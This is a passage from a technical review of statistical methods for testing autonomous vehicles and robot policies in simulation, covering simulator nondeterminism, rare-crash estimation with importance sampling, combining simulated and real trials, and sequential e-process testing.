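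An agent at its competence boundary passes cleanly only half the time, so these boundaries are not safety limits. Each point on the curves also comes from only three runs in CARLA or five in the warehouse. With three clean passes in three runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure probability is still 63%. TFv6 stopped in all 12 of its runs at blocked gaps, which gives a limit of 22% if the runs count as independent trials from one mixture of gap widths.

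The method is better suited to choosing where to run a larger test. Running all seven driving agents took about 220 hours on one graphics processor. At the same speed, 45 runs per setting instead of three would take about 3,300 hours. A faster plan is to find the boundary with a few runs per setting, choose a cell well on the safe side of it, and certify that cell with new trials. A team should also use new trials to certify a policy it has picked from several.

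### When identical runs give different results

Bulat and colleagues ran one CARLA scenario five times with the same random seed, which is supposed to make a simulation repeatable. They got two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision, after which the simulated physics diverged. The 21.5-point difference in scores is larger than the 13.3-point gap between the best and worst agents' average scores on the parked-car test.

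Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues had already measured this problem in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021). CARLA runs on a game engine, and game engines are designed to put speed ahead of exact repeatability. For example, they may split calculations among several processors, which can finish in a different order each time. In repeated runs, cars and pedestrians strayed up to 59 centimetres from their average paths. The variation stayed within the researchers' one-centimetre tolerance only when the computer used no more than 75% of its capacity and the simulation stopped at the first collision.

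Ending each trial at the first collision and scoring it as a failure removes some of the noise, but not all. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each, and 31.3% gave inconsistent results. At one junction, the same car passed safely in one run, got stuck facing another car in a second, and crashed in two more. Their follow-up, *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a newer version of CARLA and different scenarios, and found inconsistent results in 43.6% of them. Collisions with other vehicles were among the results most affected. A simpler simulator, MetaDrive, gave inconsistent results in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios.

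How simulator noise affects the number of trials needed depends on what the tester wants to know. If the claim is about one particular scene, a single run in a noisy simulator gives only one of the possible scores. If the scores of 53.7 and 32.2 were equally likely, it would take about 18 runs to estimate that scene's average score to within five points. With a perfectly repeatable simulator and agent, one run would be enough. Noise also matters when a developer fixes a fault and reruns the scene that exposed it. If the agent used to fail there half the time, a single pass is weak evidence that the fix worked.

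To make a claim about a whole range of conditions, the tester can draw a new random scene for each trial. The exact binomial limit remains valid, so an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate at 95% confidence still requires 299 trials without a failure. The simulator's noise only adds another source of chance to each trial. It matters more for numerical scores, where it adds to the variance. If it doubles the variance, the same precision requires twice as many trials.

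Rerunning a scene provides less evidence about other roads than running a new one, even if noise makes each run different. The same is true of repeated scenarios for software agents. Bulat and colleagues treat every run as an independent draw, which is reasonable for their claims about specific gaps in specific scenes. But some of the variation between runs comes from how busy the computer was, and a real car won't vary in that way.

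## Estimating rare crashes in simulated driving

A self-driving car that crashed on one trip in a hundred would be useless, so the failure probabilities that matter in driving are far below 1%. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Wang, Schlichting and colleagues measured one such probability by brute force. They ran a computer cluster for three weeks, simulating a car crossing a four-way intersection near one other vehicle. The car always came from the south. When the other vehicle did too, 707.2 million simulations produced 1,028 crashes, or 1.45 per million.

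In each trial, the car takes 23 readings of the other vehicle's position and speed through a noisy sensor and adjusts its acceleration after each one. The researchers chose the noise level "to ensure a reasonable failure rate", so the results apply to this test rather than to any real car.

| Other vehicle comes from | Simulations | Crashes | Crashes per million | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
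| South | 707,200,000 | 1,028 | 1.45 | 3.1% |
| West | 50,000,000 | 1,083 | 21.7 | 3.0% |
| East | 11,000,000 | 1,017 | 92.5 | 3.1% |
| North | 2,500,000 | 1,892 | 757 | 2.3% |

The relative error in the last column is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), divided by the rate p. This gives √((1 − p)/(np)), which is close to 1/√(np) when failures are rare. Since np is the expected number of failures, the relative error is about 1/√k, where k is the number observed. The southern case took 283 times as many simulations as the northern one but has a larger relative error, because it produced fewer crashes.

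Estimating a crash rate to within 10% at 95% confidence takes about 384 crashes, since 1.96/√384 is 0.1. At a rate of 1.45 crashes per million simulations, that means running about 264 million. Setting only an upper limit takes fewer. By the rule of three, 3 million simulations without a crash put the limit at one in a million. But an agent that crashes half as often as that limit allows has only a 22% chance of completing all 3 million without a crash.

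Wang and colleagues then trained a diffusion model, a kind of generative AI used to make images, to generate sensor errors that cause crashes. In each round, the model generates error sequences, the simulator runs them, and the model retrains on those that brought the vehicles closest together. For the southern case, training took about 16 hours on one graphics card. Afterwards, 21% of the model's sequences caused a crash, about 147,000 times the natural rate. The cross-entropy method, an older technique that here fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the sequences with the closest approaches, produced no crashes.

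The model is designed to generate unlucky conditions, so the 21% isn't an estimate of how often the car crashes. The model also misses some kinds of crash. The researchers measured its coverage, which is roughly the share of crashes from the three-week run that have a generated crash close by. Coverage was 0.80 for the southern case but only 0.43 for the western one. They could calculate it only because they already had over a thousand crashes from brute force, which a tester using such a model to save time wouldn't have.

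### How importance sampling works

Importance sampling also produces extra failures, but it corrects for them, so the result is an estimate of the real failure probability. The tester draws dangerous conditions more often than they occur in use and gives each result a weight:

weight = true probability of the conditions ÷ probability with which the tester sampled them.

The estimate is the sum of the weights of the failed trials divided by the total number of trials. If the tester samples a condition 500 times as often as it occurs, each failure in that condition has a weight of 1/500.

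Suppose the agent fails only in hard-braking trials. Hard braking occurs in 0.1% of trials and the agent fails 10% of those, so its failure probability is 10 in 100,000. If the tester makes hard braking occur in half of the trials, each braking trial has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, and each of the others has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2. The agent now fails 5% of all trials, and multiplying 5% by the braking weight of 0.002 gives the original failure probability of 10 in 100,000.

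| | Plain sampling | Braking in half of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures in 1,000 trials | 0.1 | 50 |
| Weight of each failure | 1 | 0.002 |
| Variance per trial | 0.0001 | 0.00000019 |
| Relative error after 1,000 trials | 316% | 14% |

The variance per trial is 0.05 × 0.002² − 0.0001², or 1.9 × 10⁻⁷, with importance sampling and 0.0001 × 0.9999 with plain sampling. The ratio is 526, so plain sampling would need about 526,000 trials to match the precision of these 1,000. Most of the gain comes from seeing 50 failures instead of none, which gives a relative standard error of about 1/√50, or 14%.

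In theory, the variance of the estimate can fall to zero. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that the best distribution to sample from is the distribution of failures. Every trial would then fail, and every weight would equal the failure probability. But computing those weights requires already knowing the failure probability.

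The same paper warns that the variance grows roughly exponentially with the number of random quantities in a trial. A simulated drive has many, because other vehicles choose a manoeuvre at every time step. The drive's weight is the product of the ratios for all the steps. Over 100 steps, the weight is nearly 14,000 if the true probability is 10% above the sampled one at each step, and about 0.00003 if it is 10% below. One drive with a huge weight can therefore dominate the estimate.

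### Failures outside the conditions the tester chose

Suppose the agent also has a fault unrelated to braking, such as misjudging a pale trailer on an open road, that causes 5 failures in 100,000 trials. The true failure probability is then 15 in 100,000. The tester doesn't know about this fault and runs the same 1,000 trials. About 500 of them don't involve hard braking, and the chance that the fault shows up in at least one of those is only 2.5%.

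The other 97.5% of the time, the estimate is about 10 in 100,000, with a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 13. This omits a third of the risk, and the problem is not visible in the data. When the fault shows up, its one failure has a weight of about 2, and the estimate jumps to about 210 in 100,000, which is 14 times too high. Importance sampling is unbiased, meaning that its estimates are right on average over many repetitions, but here that average combines many estimates that are too low with a few that are far too high. With the fault included, importance sampling actually reduces variance 1.5-fold compared with plain sampling, rather than 526-fold.

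Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that a tester can underestimate the failure probability and still get a small estimated error, even when the missed failures are the more common ones. In their setting, the simulated condition is a single number drawn from a normal distribution, and the agent fails if the number is too high or too low. For example, if it fails above 3 or below −2 standard deviations, the true failure probability is 2.4%. A tester who knows only about the high failures and samples around 3 will almost never get a number below −2, and will estimate 0.135% with a small estimated error. A thousand trials drawn from the original distribution would have produced about 24 failures and exposed the mistake.

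Repeating the analysis doesn't reliably reveal the problem either, because each repeat can miss the same region. In *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025), Gao and Karniadakis ran an improved version of the cross-entropy method 50 times on a mathematical test problem with three separate failure regions, one of them easy to overlook. In the hardest setting, the average estimate was off by 24%, but the runs differed from one another by only about 7%. Letting the method fit six clusters of failures instead of three raised the error to 31%.

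To reduce the error, Gao and Karniadakis draw some samples from a heavy-tailed distribution, which produces unlikely conditions more often. This cut the error to 8%, although the runs now varied by 15%. The original method was more consistent but less accurate, so close agreement between runs is weak evidence that an estimate is right.

Arief and colleagues propose estimating an upper bound instead. They train a neural network to mark out a region that contains every failure, even if it also includes some safe conditions, and then estimate the probability of that region. But the region is guaranteed to contain every failure only if making a dangerous condition more extreme never makes it safe. Driving agents don't always behave that way, as the roadside obstacles in the CARLA tests showed.

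### A limit that allows for missed failures

The exact binomial limit doesn't apply to weighted trials, because a failure no longer counts as exactly 1. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive an upper limit that holds for any number of independent trials. It depends on keeping the weights small. The tester draws a share α of the trials from the region where failures seem likely, and the rest from the true distribution. Every condition then has at least 1 − α times its true probability of being in the sample, so no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). The upper limit is

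Z + √(2V · ln(2/δ)/n) + 7W · ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where Z is the importance sampling estimate and V is the variance of the weighted results. This is Maurer and Pontil's limit from the section on robot costs, rescaled for a maximum of W instead of 1.

The braking example fits this scheme, with α close to one half and W close to 2. The table gives its 95% upper limits, assuming that braking causes all the failures and every count equals its expected value. The true rate is 10 failures in 100,000.

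| Trials | Plain sampling, exact binomial limit | Importance sampling limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 299 in 100,000 | 1,735 in 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 17.0 in 100,000 | 27.6 in 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 11.8 in 100,000 | 11.8 in 100,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 10.5 in 100,000 | 10.2 in 100,000 |

After 1,000 trials, the guaranteed limit is 1.7%, more than 100 times the top of the deceptively narrow interval and nearly six times the 0.3% limit from plain sampling. It is this high because 500 trials without braking can't rule out a fault like the one with the trailer. A tester can lower the limit somewhat by computing separate exact limits for the trials with and without braking, then weighting them by how often each condition occurs, as with the fog in the previous section. The result is about 0.75%, still above the limit from plain sampling.

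Importance sampling therefore helps less with certification than with estimation. Lowering Dietrich and colleagues' limit to one in a million at 95% confidence takes more than 8.6 million trials, even if none fails, because the last term alone is at least 8.6/n for n trials. Plain sampling needs 3 million trials without a failure. The weighted limit becomes the better choice when the agent fails occasionally and the tester can run enough trials to observe failures, because the gap between the plain limit and the true rate then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

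In one of the paper's experiments, a simulated car with adaptive cruise control has to brake behind another vehicle. The researchers calculated a set of supposedly safe starting speeds and distances by assuming that the car could brake at 8 m/s², then simulated it braking at only 3 m/s². It crashed from 0.845% of the starting points, nearly all of them close to the edge of the set. The researchers used a statistical model to locate that region and concentrated the trials there. As the number of trials, n, increased, the gap between the resulting confidence limit and the true crash rate shrank almost in proportion to 1/n, compared with roughly 1/√n for the exact binomial limit.

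In the other experiment, a simulated quadrotor had to stay within a range of heights. The statistical model missed some of the failures, so the researchers drew only 15% of the trials from the suspect region. After a million trials, with δ set to one in a million, the weighted limit was 1.38% and the binomial limit was 1.43%, while the true rate was about 1.37%. The gain was modest, and neither experiment tested the method on failures as rare as those at the intersection.

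One of the paper's co-authors works at DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment. In *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, DNV presents the method to its customers in three steps: find the region where failures are likely, target it, and certify the result. DNV acknowledges that the guarantee depends on the usual assumptions about the simulator, the operating conditions and the statistics. It contrasts the method with reports that only state that a test found no failures. This comparison undersells plain testing, since the exact binomial limit also gives a numerical bound when a test finds no failures, often with fewer trials.

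### From a simulated rocket to a commercial truck

Other methods estimate the probability of a rare failure in stages. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes one of these, subset simulation, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, one drive in ten might bring two cars within 20 metres of each other, and one in ten of those might bring them within 10 metres. If a crash is the sixth such step, it happens in one drive in a million. The tester estimates the probability of each step separately and multiplies the results.

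Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues refine this idea in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020). They use gradual, overlapping steps and a neural network that reshapes each distribution to resemble the next. They tested the method on a simulated rocket that must land on a pad in gusty wind and misses about 2.3 times in 100,000. With the same number of simulations, the typical error was 10% for their method and 105% for plain sampling.

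Two AI drivers in a racing game had almost the same average score, 903 and 899, but one did disastrously about 25 times in a million races and the other about 9.5 times. Staged methods can be less accurate than plain sampling, however. On a task in which a car has to climb out of a valley, an older staged method had a typical error of 74%, compared with 49% for plain sampling.

A 2023 study in *Nature* applied a method its researchers called dense reinforcement learning to traffic. According to Michigan Engineering (2023), the researchers trained the neural networks that choose manoeuvres only on safety-critical moments, so that test vehicles would meet rare events sooner. Members of the same group have since built a complete driving test, which Liu, Wang and colleagues describe in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026).

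The test uses importance sampling in simulated traffic. At each moment, the program rates the vehicles around the car under test. A vehicle's rating combines how likely its driver is to make each manoeuvre with how likely that manoeuvre is to cause a crash. The program makes dangerous manoeuvres more likely for the highest-rated vehicle and lets the others drive normally. This limits the number of likelihood ratios that go into the importance weight.

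*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) applied the test to Autoware, an open-source self-driving system. The researchers first checked the simulated traffic against Michigan's crash records. Simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the recorded rate of 3.00. Autoware then drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated town and crashed at an estimated rate of 3.01 times per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The researchers gave Autoware the exact positions of the other vehicles, so the result covers its decisions but not its ability to see.

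The team's earlier paper, *TeraSim* (2025), put Autoware's rate at 4.16 crashes per thousand miles after about 6,000 laps. The newer figure is 28% lower. Neither paper gives a confidence interval, so a reader can't tell how much of the difference is due to chance and how much to changes in the software or the simulated traffic. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* criticises other studies for similar omissions. The gap between Autoware and human drivers is so large that an interval would hardly affect the conclusion, but it would matter for a car that crashed about as often as people do.

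To judge which manoeuvres are dangerous, the program uses a model of a human driver in place of the car under test. This keeps the test fair to different cars, but a self-driving car can fail where a person wouldn't. The test found two such failures in Autoware. The software got stuck in a small roundabout when another vehicle edged in at one particular position, a bug its developers have since fixed. It also stopped at a green light because it predicted that a car on the cross street would run a red one. But the program doesn't increase the frequency of situations that the human model rates as harmless, so a rare fault in one of them is as easy to miss as the one with the trailer.

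Crashes are harder to find in a commercial system. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Warner, Eddy and colleagues tested the software that plans the movements of a Torc Robotics self-driving truck. In the simulations, another vehicle cut in front of the truck while random errors distorted the truck's reading of its position. A simple textbook driving model crashed in 40% of plain trials, while the commercial software had no crashes in 2,000.

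Two search methods then found crashes within 300 trials each. Adaptive stress testing, which rewards a learning program for finding likely errors that lead to a crash, caused a crash in about 95% of its trials, but these crashes tended to follow a single pattern. Diffusion-based failure sampling, which is related to the model in the intersection study, found only nine crashes, but they were more varied and came from more plausible errors. In four of the nine, the truck couldn't have braked hard enough to avoid the collision. The researchers attributed the other five to the planning software.

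These crashes are compatible with the absence of crashes in the 2,000 plain trials. Those trials give a 95% upper limit of 0.15% on the truck's crash probability in this scenario, and the searches show that the probability isn't zero. The searches don't narrow the range further, because neither weighted its crashes by how often such errors would occur. A tester could use the crashes to decide where to concentrate a weighted test. Starting from the varied set and keeping a good share of plain trials would be safer, because a test that samples only around one pattern of failure can't estimate the risk from the others.

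## Combining many simulated trials with a few real ones

A tester can measure simulator error with a few dozen real trials rather than guess an allowance for it as in the section on robot costs. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* presents a method called SureSim, in which a real robot repeats some of the simulated trials to measure the error.

### Measuring the simulator's error on matched pairs

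The tester draws scenes at random from the conditions of use. In n of them, the robot runs once in reality and once in a simulated copy of the same scene, which gives n pairs of scores. In N further scenes, it runs only in simulation. The estimate of the robot's real average score is

mean simulated score over the N scenes + mean of (real score − simulated score) over the n pairs.

If the robot passes 90% of the N simulated scenes, and its real pass rate in the paired trials is 8 points below its simulated one, the estimate is 82%. A simulator that overstates the robot's pass rate by the same amount everywhere does not bias the estimate, because the second term corrects for it.

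The two terms come from separate scenes, so their variances add:

Var(real − sim)/n + Var(sim)/N.

Simulated trials are cheap, so the tester can make N large enough for the second part to almost vanish. The first part shrinks only with more real trials, and its size depends on how often the simulator gets individual scenes right. Suppose the robot passes 80% of trials in both settings, and the two results disagree in 10% of scenes, equally often in each direction. A typical 100 pairs then look like this:

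| | Real pass | Real failure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated pass | 75 | 5 |
| Simulated failure | 5 | 15 |

The difference between the real and simulated scores is 0 in 90 pairs, +1 in five and −1 in five, so its mean is 0 and its variance is 0.10. The variance of the real scores alone is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. With many simulations, the interval is √(0.10/0.16), or 0.79, times as wide as one from the real trials alone, so 100 pairs give an interval as narrow as 160 real trials would.

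If the simulated and real results disagree in 30% of scenes, the variance of the difference is 0.30 and the interval is 37% wider than if the tester had ignored the simulator. The simulator narrows the interval only if they disagree in fewer than 16% of scenes. A simulator that passed 80% of scenes at random would disagree with the real results 32% of the time.

Adding too few simulations can also increase the standard error. At 10% disagreement, 100 real trials alone give a standard error of 4.0 percentage points. Adding 100 simulations raises it to 5.1 points, while adding 1,000 instead lowers it to 3.4 and adding 10,000 lowers it to 3.2. Simulations beyond that barely reduce it.

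### Giving the simulator less weight

A tester can avoid the loss at 30% disagreement by relying less on the simulator when it predicts badly. Statisticians call the technique control variates, and Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, apply it to cars and robots. They multiply every simulated score by a weight, β, in both terms of the estimate. A weight of 1 gives SureSim's estimate, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulator. The variance becomes

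Var(real − β · sim)/n + β² · Var(sim)/N.

This is a quadratic in β, with its minimum at

β = N/(N + n) · Cov(real, sim)/Var(sim).

Substituting this weight back in gives a variance of

(1 − N/(N + n) · ρ²) · Var(real)/n,

where ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated scores. The expression in brackets is never above 1, so at the best weight the simulator can't widen the interval. The table shows the change in width for the robot with an 80% pass rate, assuming unlimited simulations. The best weight then equals the correlation.

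| Disagreement | Correlation | Width at full weight | Width at best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.84 | 44% narrower | 46% narrower |
| 10% | 0.69 | 21% narrower | 27% narrower |
| 16% | 0.50 | no change | 13% narrower |
| 30% | 0.06 | 37% wider | 0.2% narrower |

The tester doesn't know the best weight and has to estimate it from the pairs. With few pairs, the estimated weight can fit chance patterns in them, which makes the calculated variance too small. The SureSim researchers tested this on artificial data with 100 pairs. At lower confidence levels, the control-variate intervals contained the true mean less often than they should have, and adding simulations made the shortfall worse. Luo and colleagues acknowledge a small bias and suggest estimating the weight from separate data. This removes the bias, but the estimated variance can still be too low by chance.

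SureSim keeps the weight at 1 and calculates its interval with the betting method for bounded scores, which is valid for any number of trials. A hedged version allocates a quarter of the error rate to an interval from the real trials alone, in case the simulator is poor.

### How many real trials the pairs saved

The SureSim researchers tested two policies on a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items. They made 3D models of about 120 real objects from single photographs and added others from an online library. One policy learned from 200 demonstrations with a tomato. The other was π0, a general-purpose robot model that they fine-tuned on seven objects. The researchers gave both policies partial credit, such as half marks for grasping the object without delivering it.

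The tomato policy scored an average of 17.4% on the library objects in simulation. On the paired objects it averaged 24.6% in reality and 18.8% in simulation, so the correction was +5.8 points and the estimate was 23.2%. The 90% interval narrowed from 18.7 points to 16.0. Each of the 60 pairs averaged five real runs of one object, so this modest precision required 300 real runs.

Luo and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, used a simulator that reconstructs scenes from a car's own recordings. They estimated how close the car came, on average, to another vehicle at intersections. The next table compares their results with SureSim's. The saving is relative to the number of real trials needed for an equally narrow interval without simulation.

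| Real system | Pairs | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, tomato policy | 60 | 0.70 | over 25% |
| Arm, π0, four starting positions | 60 | 0.59 | over 20% |
| Arm, π0, three easier positions | 60 | −0.05 | none |
| Car at intersections | 138 | 0.995 | 83% (138 instead of 807) |
| Four-legged robot | 200 | 0.07 | almost none |

For the four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues trained a small model on 50 of the pairs to predict the real score from the simulated score and the command the robot had received. The correlation rose to 0.62. They calculated that 145 pairs could then replace 200 real trials, but this count excludes the 50 pairs used for training. Including them brings the total to 195, so the gain was small.

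In the easier positions (third row of the table), π0's average real score was 98.3%, and the simulator couldn't predict the few trials that went wrong. This is discouraging for certification, because an agent that is nearly ready for approval will usually be in the same situation. For an agent that fails 1% of trials both in simulation and in reality, SureSim's estimate improves on real trials alone only if the simulator reproduces about half of the real failures in the same scenes.

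If the agent passes every simulated trial, the simulations can't tighten the limit on its real failure rate. They can't distinguish a good agent from a lucky one, so a 1% limit at 95% confidence still requires 299 failure-free real trials, regardless of the number of simulations.

Both methods also estimate averages, and Luo and colleagues stress that a full safety case needs measurements of rare, severe events as well.

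### Why repeated checks approve too many agents

Real trials are run one at a time, and a tester who pays for each will want to stop as soon as the results look good enough. The exact binomial limit assumes a fixed number of trials, so stopping early or extending the test based on the results raises the rate of false acceptance.

Suppose the acceptance threshold is a failure probability of 5%, and an agent's true failure probability is slightly higher. The tester plans 59 trials and will approve the agent if it never fails. It fails once, so the tester extends the test to 93 trials, where the exact binomial limit allows one failure, and then to 124 and 153. The last column shows the chance that the agent has been approved at or before each check.

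| Check after | Failures allowed | Chance of approval so far |
|---|---|---|
| 59 trials | 0 | 4.8% |
| 93 trials | 1 | 7.5% |
| 124 trials | 2 | 9.3% |
| 153 trials | 3 | 10.6% |

By the fourth check, the chance of false acceptance is more than double the permitted 5%. If the tester keeps checking indefinitely, the agent is certain to pass eventually. The tester can divide the error rate among a planned series of checks, as with the cells of a noise grid, but each extra check makes all of them stricter.

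An e-process avoids the problem. It is a running score that measures the evidence against a proposed value, and the tester can look at it after every trial. One example is the wealth of the gambler from the section on robot costs, who starts with $1. If the proposed mean is μ₀, the score in trial t is yₜ and the stake is λₜ, the wealth after n trials is the product of

1 + λₜ(yₜ − μ₀), for t = 1, 2, …, n.

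When μ₀ is the true mean, each factor averages exactly 1 for any stake the gambler fixes before seeing the score, so the average wealth stays at $1. If many such gamblers play and each retires on reaching $20, their average wealth is still $1 and none can go below zero, so at most one in 20 can ever retire. This result, Ville's inequality, covers the whole test, so the tester can stop at any time. The confidence interval consists of all the means against which the gambler has never reached $20.

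### Letting simulators place the bets

The size of the stake doesn't affect whether the interval is valid, but it does affect how quickly wrong means drop out. A gambler with no outside information has to learn from the real trials how to bet, and bets poorly at first. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, let simulators choose the stakes. If the simulators predict a mean score of m with variance v, the stake is

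λ = κ(m − μ₀)/(v + (m − μ₀)²),

where κ, between 0 and 1, sets how boldly to bet. The formula is a version of the Kelly rule, which gamblers and investors use to make money grow quickly. As Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, explain it, one should bet more when the advantage is large and less when the outcome is uncertain.

For example, suppose the proposed pass rate is 60% and the simulators predict 90%. The variance of a pass-or-fail score at 90% is 0.09, so with κ = ½ the stake is 0.83. Each pass multiplies the gambler's money by 1.33, and each failure halves it. If the robot passes its first 11 real trials, the gambler has more than $20, which rules out 60%. With one failure along the way, ruling out 60% takes 14 trials.

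The method can use hundreds of simulators at once. It weights each one by how well its predicted mean and variance have fit the real scores so far, then bets on the weighted average. Unlike SureSim, it doesn't need a simulated copy of each real trial.

If every simulator is wrong, the gambler loses money and the interval stays wide but remains valid, because only real scores change the gambler's wealth. Mahboob and colleagues argue that a simulator can be "wrong but informative", for example when it correctly predicts that scores will be above the current estimate. Their method gives a weighted average without a confidence interval.

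The simulators can't provide evidence that the real trials lack, so the betting method also needs at least 299 real trials without a failure. Against a proposed pass rate of 99%, one pass can multiply a gambler's money by at most 1/0.99, and (1/0.99)ⁿ first exceeds 20 at n = 299. To grow the money that fast, the gambler has to stake all of it on every trial, so a single failure would lose everything. A gambler who stakes half each time still has money after a failure but needs 595 passes in a row.

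In their later paper on performance certificates, Chen and Weng tested the method on synthetic data and on three robots. A humanoid followed joystick commands, a four-legged robot took blows from a 500-gram steel ball on a pendulum, and a wheeled robot arm located small targets while moving. The intervals were 52% narrower on average than those of nine other methods. The advantage fell to 32% with at most 30 real trials and to 10% with at most 10.

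Chen and Weng report interval widths rather than trials saved. If width fell in proportion to 1/√n, narrowing an interval by 32% would take about 2.2 times as many trials. That figure isn't comparable with SureSim's savings of 20% to 25%, because SureSim's baseline is an efficient betting method, whereas Chen and Weng's average includes comparisons with looser methods such as Hoeffding's.

Chen and Weng had no simulator for two of the three robots, so they replayed old test results and let the gambler consult banks of artificial distributions, one with 756 members. Much of the improvement can therefore come from betting sensibly on a wide range of guesses, without any simulated physics. A deliberately biased bank still narrowed the intervals by 23% on average, but the spread was 60 percentage points, so it probably widened them in some tests.

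### 240 simulated passes and 42 lights that were still on

An average correction can hide the disagreements that matter most. In the table of 100 pairs, five simulated passes were real failures and five simulated failures were real passes. These cancel in the average, but a certifier should worry far more about the simulated passes that were real failures. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures these directly using false clearance risk, the probability that an agent fails in reality given that it passed in simulation.

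Zhan and colleagues studied agents that control smart homes. In one set of 240 simulated trials, every attempt to switch a light on or off passed. The researchers repeated the trials with the lights in a real home and checked the results in four ways.

| What the test checked | Real failures among 240 simulated passes |
|---|---|
| The system had reported the command complete | 240 |
| The system reported the light's state correctly | 20 |
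| A camera saw the light in the right state | 42 |
| The light was in the right state after settling | 0 |

The failures the camera recorded all happened when the agent switched a light off and checked the result within a quarter of a second, before the light had gone off. This brief delay is harmless for a lamp, but if an agent switches off a heater and moves on, there may be nothing else monitoring the heater. If the 240 simulated passes had been independent trials of the real system, the 95% upper limit on its failure probability would have been 1.2%, but the camera recorded a failure rate of 17.5%.

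A second simulator would not have helped. Zhan and colleagues compared two on 160 stored trials, and their results matched on every trial that both could evaluate. Requiring a pass from both lowered the real failure rate among approved trials from 18.8% to 17.5%, but only because the second simulator's clock was too coarse to evaluate a quarter of the trials. If two simulators omit the same delay, their agreement is not evidence that the delay doesn't exist.

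### Predicting which passes will fail

Zhan and colleagues then tried to predict false clearances. They sorted the earlier trials by what the test checked, which way the light switched and which devices were involved. If k of a group's n simulated passes were false clearances, they predicted a risk of (k + ½)/(n + 1) for that group. They fixed these predictions before testing a new arrangement, in which opening a door turned a lamp on or off. In this test, the initial passes came from the real control software running with virtual devices rather than from the simulator.

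They scored the predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of failure and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 for a pass). Lower scores are better.

| Prediction method | 36 trials, natural light | 96 trials, controlled light |
|---|---|---|
| Trust every pass | 0.191 | 0.317 |
| Use only the device arrangement and timing | 0.162 | 0.200 |
| SimVerity's risk profile | 0.111 | 0.088 |
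| Look up each device's past delays | 0.164 | 0.034 |

The profile beat the method based only on arrangement and timing in all 11 test sessions. It also did better than a forecaster who knew the overall failure rate in advance and predicted it for every trial, which would have scored 0.157 and 0.219. In the larger test, however, the table of each device's past delays was much more accurate than the profile, and did better in seven of the eight sessions. Zhan and colleagues suggest that memorising a device works best when conditions stay the same, while the profile may work better when they change. That is plausible, but the three sessions in the smaller test are too few to settle it.

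Six of the eight sessions in the larger test produced identical results trial by trial, so the eight sessions amount to fewer than eight independent tests. All the predictions come from one home. In an office and a second home, the researchers found no failures in the reported or settled states, because the devices there reported a change only after confirming it. The cameras at those sites were too slow to check for brief delays, and SimVerity records such cases as "abstain" rather than as passes. Zhan and colleagues say that their profile estimates risk and does not certify anything.

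### Real trials from the conditions of use

SureSim, Sim2Val and the betting method require the real trials to be a random sample of the conditions in which the agent will work. Suppose a simulator overstates a robot's pass rate by 2 points in clear weather and by 20 in fog, and a fifth of real trips are foggy. The correct adjustment is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20, or 5.6 points. If the tester runs the real trials only on clear days, the pairs show an error of 2 points, and the estimate stays 3.6 points too high however many simulations the tester adds. The betting method's interval would be valid only for the pass rate in clear weather.

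Luo and colleagues admit that companies often bias their data collection toward interesting or dangerous scenes. They suggest treating this as a form of importance sampling, but the tester would then need to know how often each kind of scene occurs.

The extra simulated scenes in SureSim and Sim2Val must also come from the same conditions as the real trials. In the test of π0 with four starting positions, the average simulated score was 82.0% on copies of the real objects but 77.2% on the library objects. The corrected estimate was therefore 77.7%, although the robot averaged 82.5% in its real trials. The gap may be due to chance, but if the library objects were harder, the estimate reflects performance on those objects rather than on the real kitchen items. The researchers removed library objects with no real counterpart, but they acknowledge that no large collection of real objects with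 matching 3D models exists yet.

Pairing is another obstacle, because nobody can restage a near miss on a motorway with the same drivers the way a laboratory can put the same toy in the same place twice. Recorded drives solve this problem for cars, provided the reconstructed traffic reacts realistically when the simulated car behaves differently from the recorded one. Every real trial also exposes people or equipment to the failures under test, so these methods suit a robot arm better than a vehicle at high speed.

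Researchers rarely test whether a flaw in a simulator changes the final verdict. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies selected from 4,195 publications. About three quarters of them try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, for instance with more lifelike camera images, and 94% report some form of measurement or validation. But only 61 combine measurements from at least two of four areas: sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes, and only three cover all four. Measurements from one area can mislead, because a small timing error can determine whether a car brakes in time, and a more realistic image can leave its driving unchanged.

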